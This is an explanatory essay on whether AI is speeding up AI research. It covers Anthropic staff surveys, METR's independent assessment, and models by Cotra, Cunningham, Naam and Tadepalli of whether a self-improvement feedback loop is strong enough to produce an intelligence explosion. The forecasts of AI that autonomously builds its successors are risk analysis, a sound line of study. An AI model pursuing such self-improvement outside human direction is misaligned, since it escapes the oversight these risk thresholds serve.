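In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, on one straightforward reading, a fourfold gain would require AI to be as valuable as giving every technical employee four hours for each hour they work, including time for meetings and thinking. The essay rates this as very unlikely.

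METR's studies have found smaller gains. Its survey of technical workers in early 2026 put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and its 2025 study of experienced open-source developers found AI made them less productive. These people differ from Anthropic's staff, and those in the 2025 study had much weaker tools, so the gap doesn't prove the staff were wrong. But METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

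METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report to argue that its models could not yet automate research. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low but based that judgment on other evidence.

People can also produce much more without speeding up research to the same degree. In an earlier study of its staff, Anthropic found that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have happened. Some of it was useful but optional, such as interactive charts. Another reason is that faster coding leaves people waiting for something else, and human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. If coding takes half of an engineer's time and becomes eight times as fast, while everything else stays the same, the whole job goes only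 about 1.8 times as fast:

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/8} \approx 1.8$$

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR read a private version of the report and calculated from one of its leading indicators that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.97. Anthropic also conceded in the private version that the true factor might exceed two. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic had become less confident in its public claim because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements.

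### An outside measurement at Anthropic

The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, computing, headcount and the use of AI.

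Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

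*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Taken literally, this means AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

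Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, the finding that matters most for a feedback loop.

If AI doubles the overall pace of AI progress, it must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If each normally contributes one unit a year and computing power keeps its old pace, algorithms must contribute three units to double the total from two to four. Cotra's range, allowing for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's part in it, is about two to three times the old rate.

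Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments grows no faster than before, a two- to threefold gain in algorithms requires labour to speed up by the square of that gain, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times with the company's internal models. The agreement between these estimates is encouraging but weak evidence, because self-reports have been unreliable and the squaring assumes that labour and experiments matter equally.

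Anthropic has its own warning threshold, which is met when AI plausibly makes progress twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic said in an early November filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. A doubled pace is a good reason for an alarm, but progress could stay at that pace rather than keep accelerating.

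### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the feedback is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, the gain in research productivity from better AI, and the gain in AI ability from better algorithms. Growth accelerates if the product is above one.

They take the return to research as roughly one, because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research effort also roughly tripled. For the gain from better algorithms, they use Epoch AI's data on training compute and scores on the capabilities index. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so one point costs roughly a 15 per cent gain. If *x* is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point, the condition is

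$$1 \times x \times 6.5 > 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x > \frac{1}{6.5} \approx 0.15$$

For the loop to reach the threshold, a point that takes a 15 per cent gain in algorithms must make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. The loop would be at the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

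To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues begin with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the gain per point is

$$x = \frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087$$

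or about 9 per cent. Multiplying by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very probably too high, which would make the loop weaker still. The same formula shows what other gains over those 16 points would imply.

| Gain in research productivity | Gain per index point | Strength of the loop |
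|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6% | 0.11 |
| 1.6 times | 2.9% | 0.19 |
| 2 times | 4.3% | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 8.7% | 0.56 |
| 12 times | 15.5% | 1.01 |

Naam (2026) uses the same model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and concludes that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its current strength between 0.1 and 0.2. If the other inputs are the same, AI would have made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. This is close to the lower end of METR's survey of technical workers and far below what Anthropic's staff report. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

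Writing in September, Naam saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's November study is evidence that progress had sped up at Anthropic, and by Cotra's reasoning, such a speedup requires a gain in researchers' productivity much larger than 1.6 times. But that evidence concerns newer models, which probably score more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the larger gain would be spread over more points and would not necessarily mean a stronger loop.

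Tadepalli's estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* are more favourable to an explosion. In his model, an explosion requires both the efficiency of AI researchers and their capability, meaning the share of tasks they can do, to grow fast enough, so each must have a return above one. He estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (interval 0.60 to 8.22).

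The capability estimate comes from the growth of METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that each doubling of the horizon removes the same fraction of the tasks that still need people. If that fraction is a quarter and the elasticity of substitution is 0.61, the most research a laboratory could do with unlimited AI labour roughly doubles each time the horizon does. If that maximum grows faster than the research effort needed to raise it, the return is above one.

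This method is reliable only to the extent that METR's tasks resemble real research. If the last tasks left to humans are hard because they need judgement, rather than because they take a long time, the time horizon could keep doubling while humans still have to do those tasks.

When Tadepalli ran the model many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of runs. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of them. The rate of efficiency progress matters more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, but in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

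Any lasting acceleration, however gentle, counts as an explosion in the model, so the 49 per cent is not the chance of FOOM. At Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07, with *β* at 0.5, the growth exponent is only about 1.035. If technology initially grows at 70 per cent a year, a thousandfold gain would take almost nine years, compared with about ten under steady exponential growth.

### Why the estimates differ

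The estimates are more consistent than they seem because they describe different stages of automation. Forethought puts the return to research between 0.5 and 2, and considers what would happen once AI could do all the research. In that case, with a fixed stock of chips, the strength of the loop equals the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues put the same return at about one, and Tadepalli puts the return for efficiency at 1.07. The figure of 0.56 is lower because it describes a period when people still did much of the work. The loop could therefore be too weak today but close to the threshold after full automation.

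The inputs are also very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times for the whole process of building a model. Using the higher figure would more than double the return to research and lower the threshold from 15 per cent a point to about 7, below the 9 per cent implied by the staff's estimate. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold, to about 32 per cent if effort grows tenfold while algorithms only triple in efficiency. OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests that effort may have grown faster than the calculation assumes, but outsiders can't tell by how much without knowing the agents' share of spending.

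The fourfold estimate is also limited to people's output, and research needs experiments too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and nothing else improves, a fourfold gain in labour makes research only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, times as productive. The strength of the loop then falls from 0.56 to 0.19, which is within Naam's range. Much of the gap between 0.56 and Naam's figure could therefore come from different weights on labour.

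The calculation also combines Opus 4.8's 16 points with what the staff said about Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8, the gain per point is smaller.

More importantly, 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably risen. If the first eight points made research 1.3 times as productive and the next eight raised that to four times, the gain would have been about 3 per cent a point at first and 14 per cent later, which is just below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. However, Tadepalli's model could be too optimistic because it leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments.

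The faster pace that METR found could occur even with a self-improvement loop below the threshold, because AI companies have also been adding staff and chips. METR also compared only two periods. On Christiano's view, each doubling in the pace of research should take less time than the last, and one possible doubling is not enough to tell whether the next will be quicker.

Companies could narrow the disagreement without revealing their methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish their spending on agents, staff and experiments. A cheap way to learn whether chips limit research would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Randomly giving some teams more of each would provide better evidence but be expensive.

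### What informed people expect

In August 2025 METR published a pilot study in which experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction, estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. About a year later, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled. On the capabilities index, a doubled pace corresponds roughly to a doubled growth rate of effective compute, so Anthropic may already be about halfway to the tripling that the forecasters thought unlikely. The comparison is loose because progress elsewhere may have accelerated less.

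In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI "that could autonomously build its own successor" by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. Such a system would cross the threshold of full automation, but its successors might still improve slowly if the return to research were below one. Ege Erdil's November estimate of about 20 per cent is for a more demanding event, an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, so the two forecasts may be closer than they look.

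METR's November findings have led some people to expect much faster change. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz writes that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that needs no human help, may be less than a year away, and puts current progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Patel cites the METR study and the advance in mathematics as evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. All three rely partly on the same measurement from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be.

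Anthropic thinks AI development is probably heading towards a stage in which AI does most of the work while people set the direction and judge the results. It considers a stall unlikely because none of its measures has levelled off yet, but it does not treat fully automated self-improvement as inevitable.

Politics could also slow the loop. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. If governments or companies agreed to one, slow progress would be poor evidence that the feedback itself was weak.
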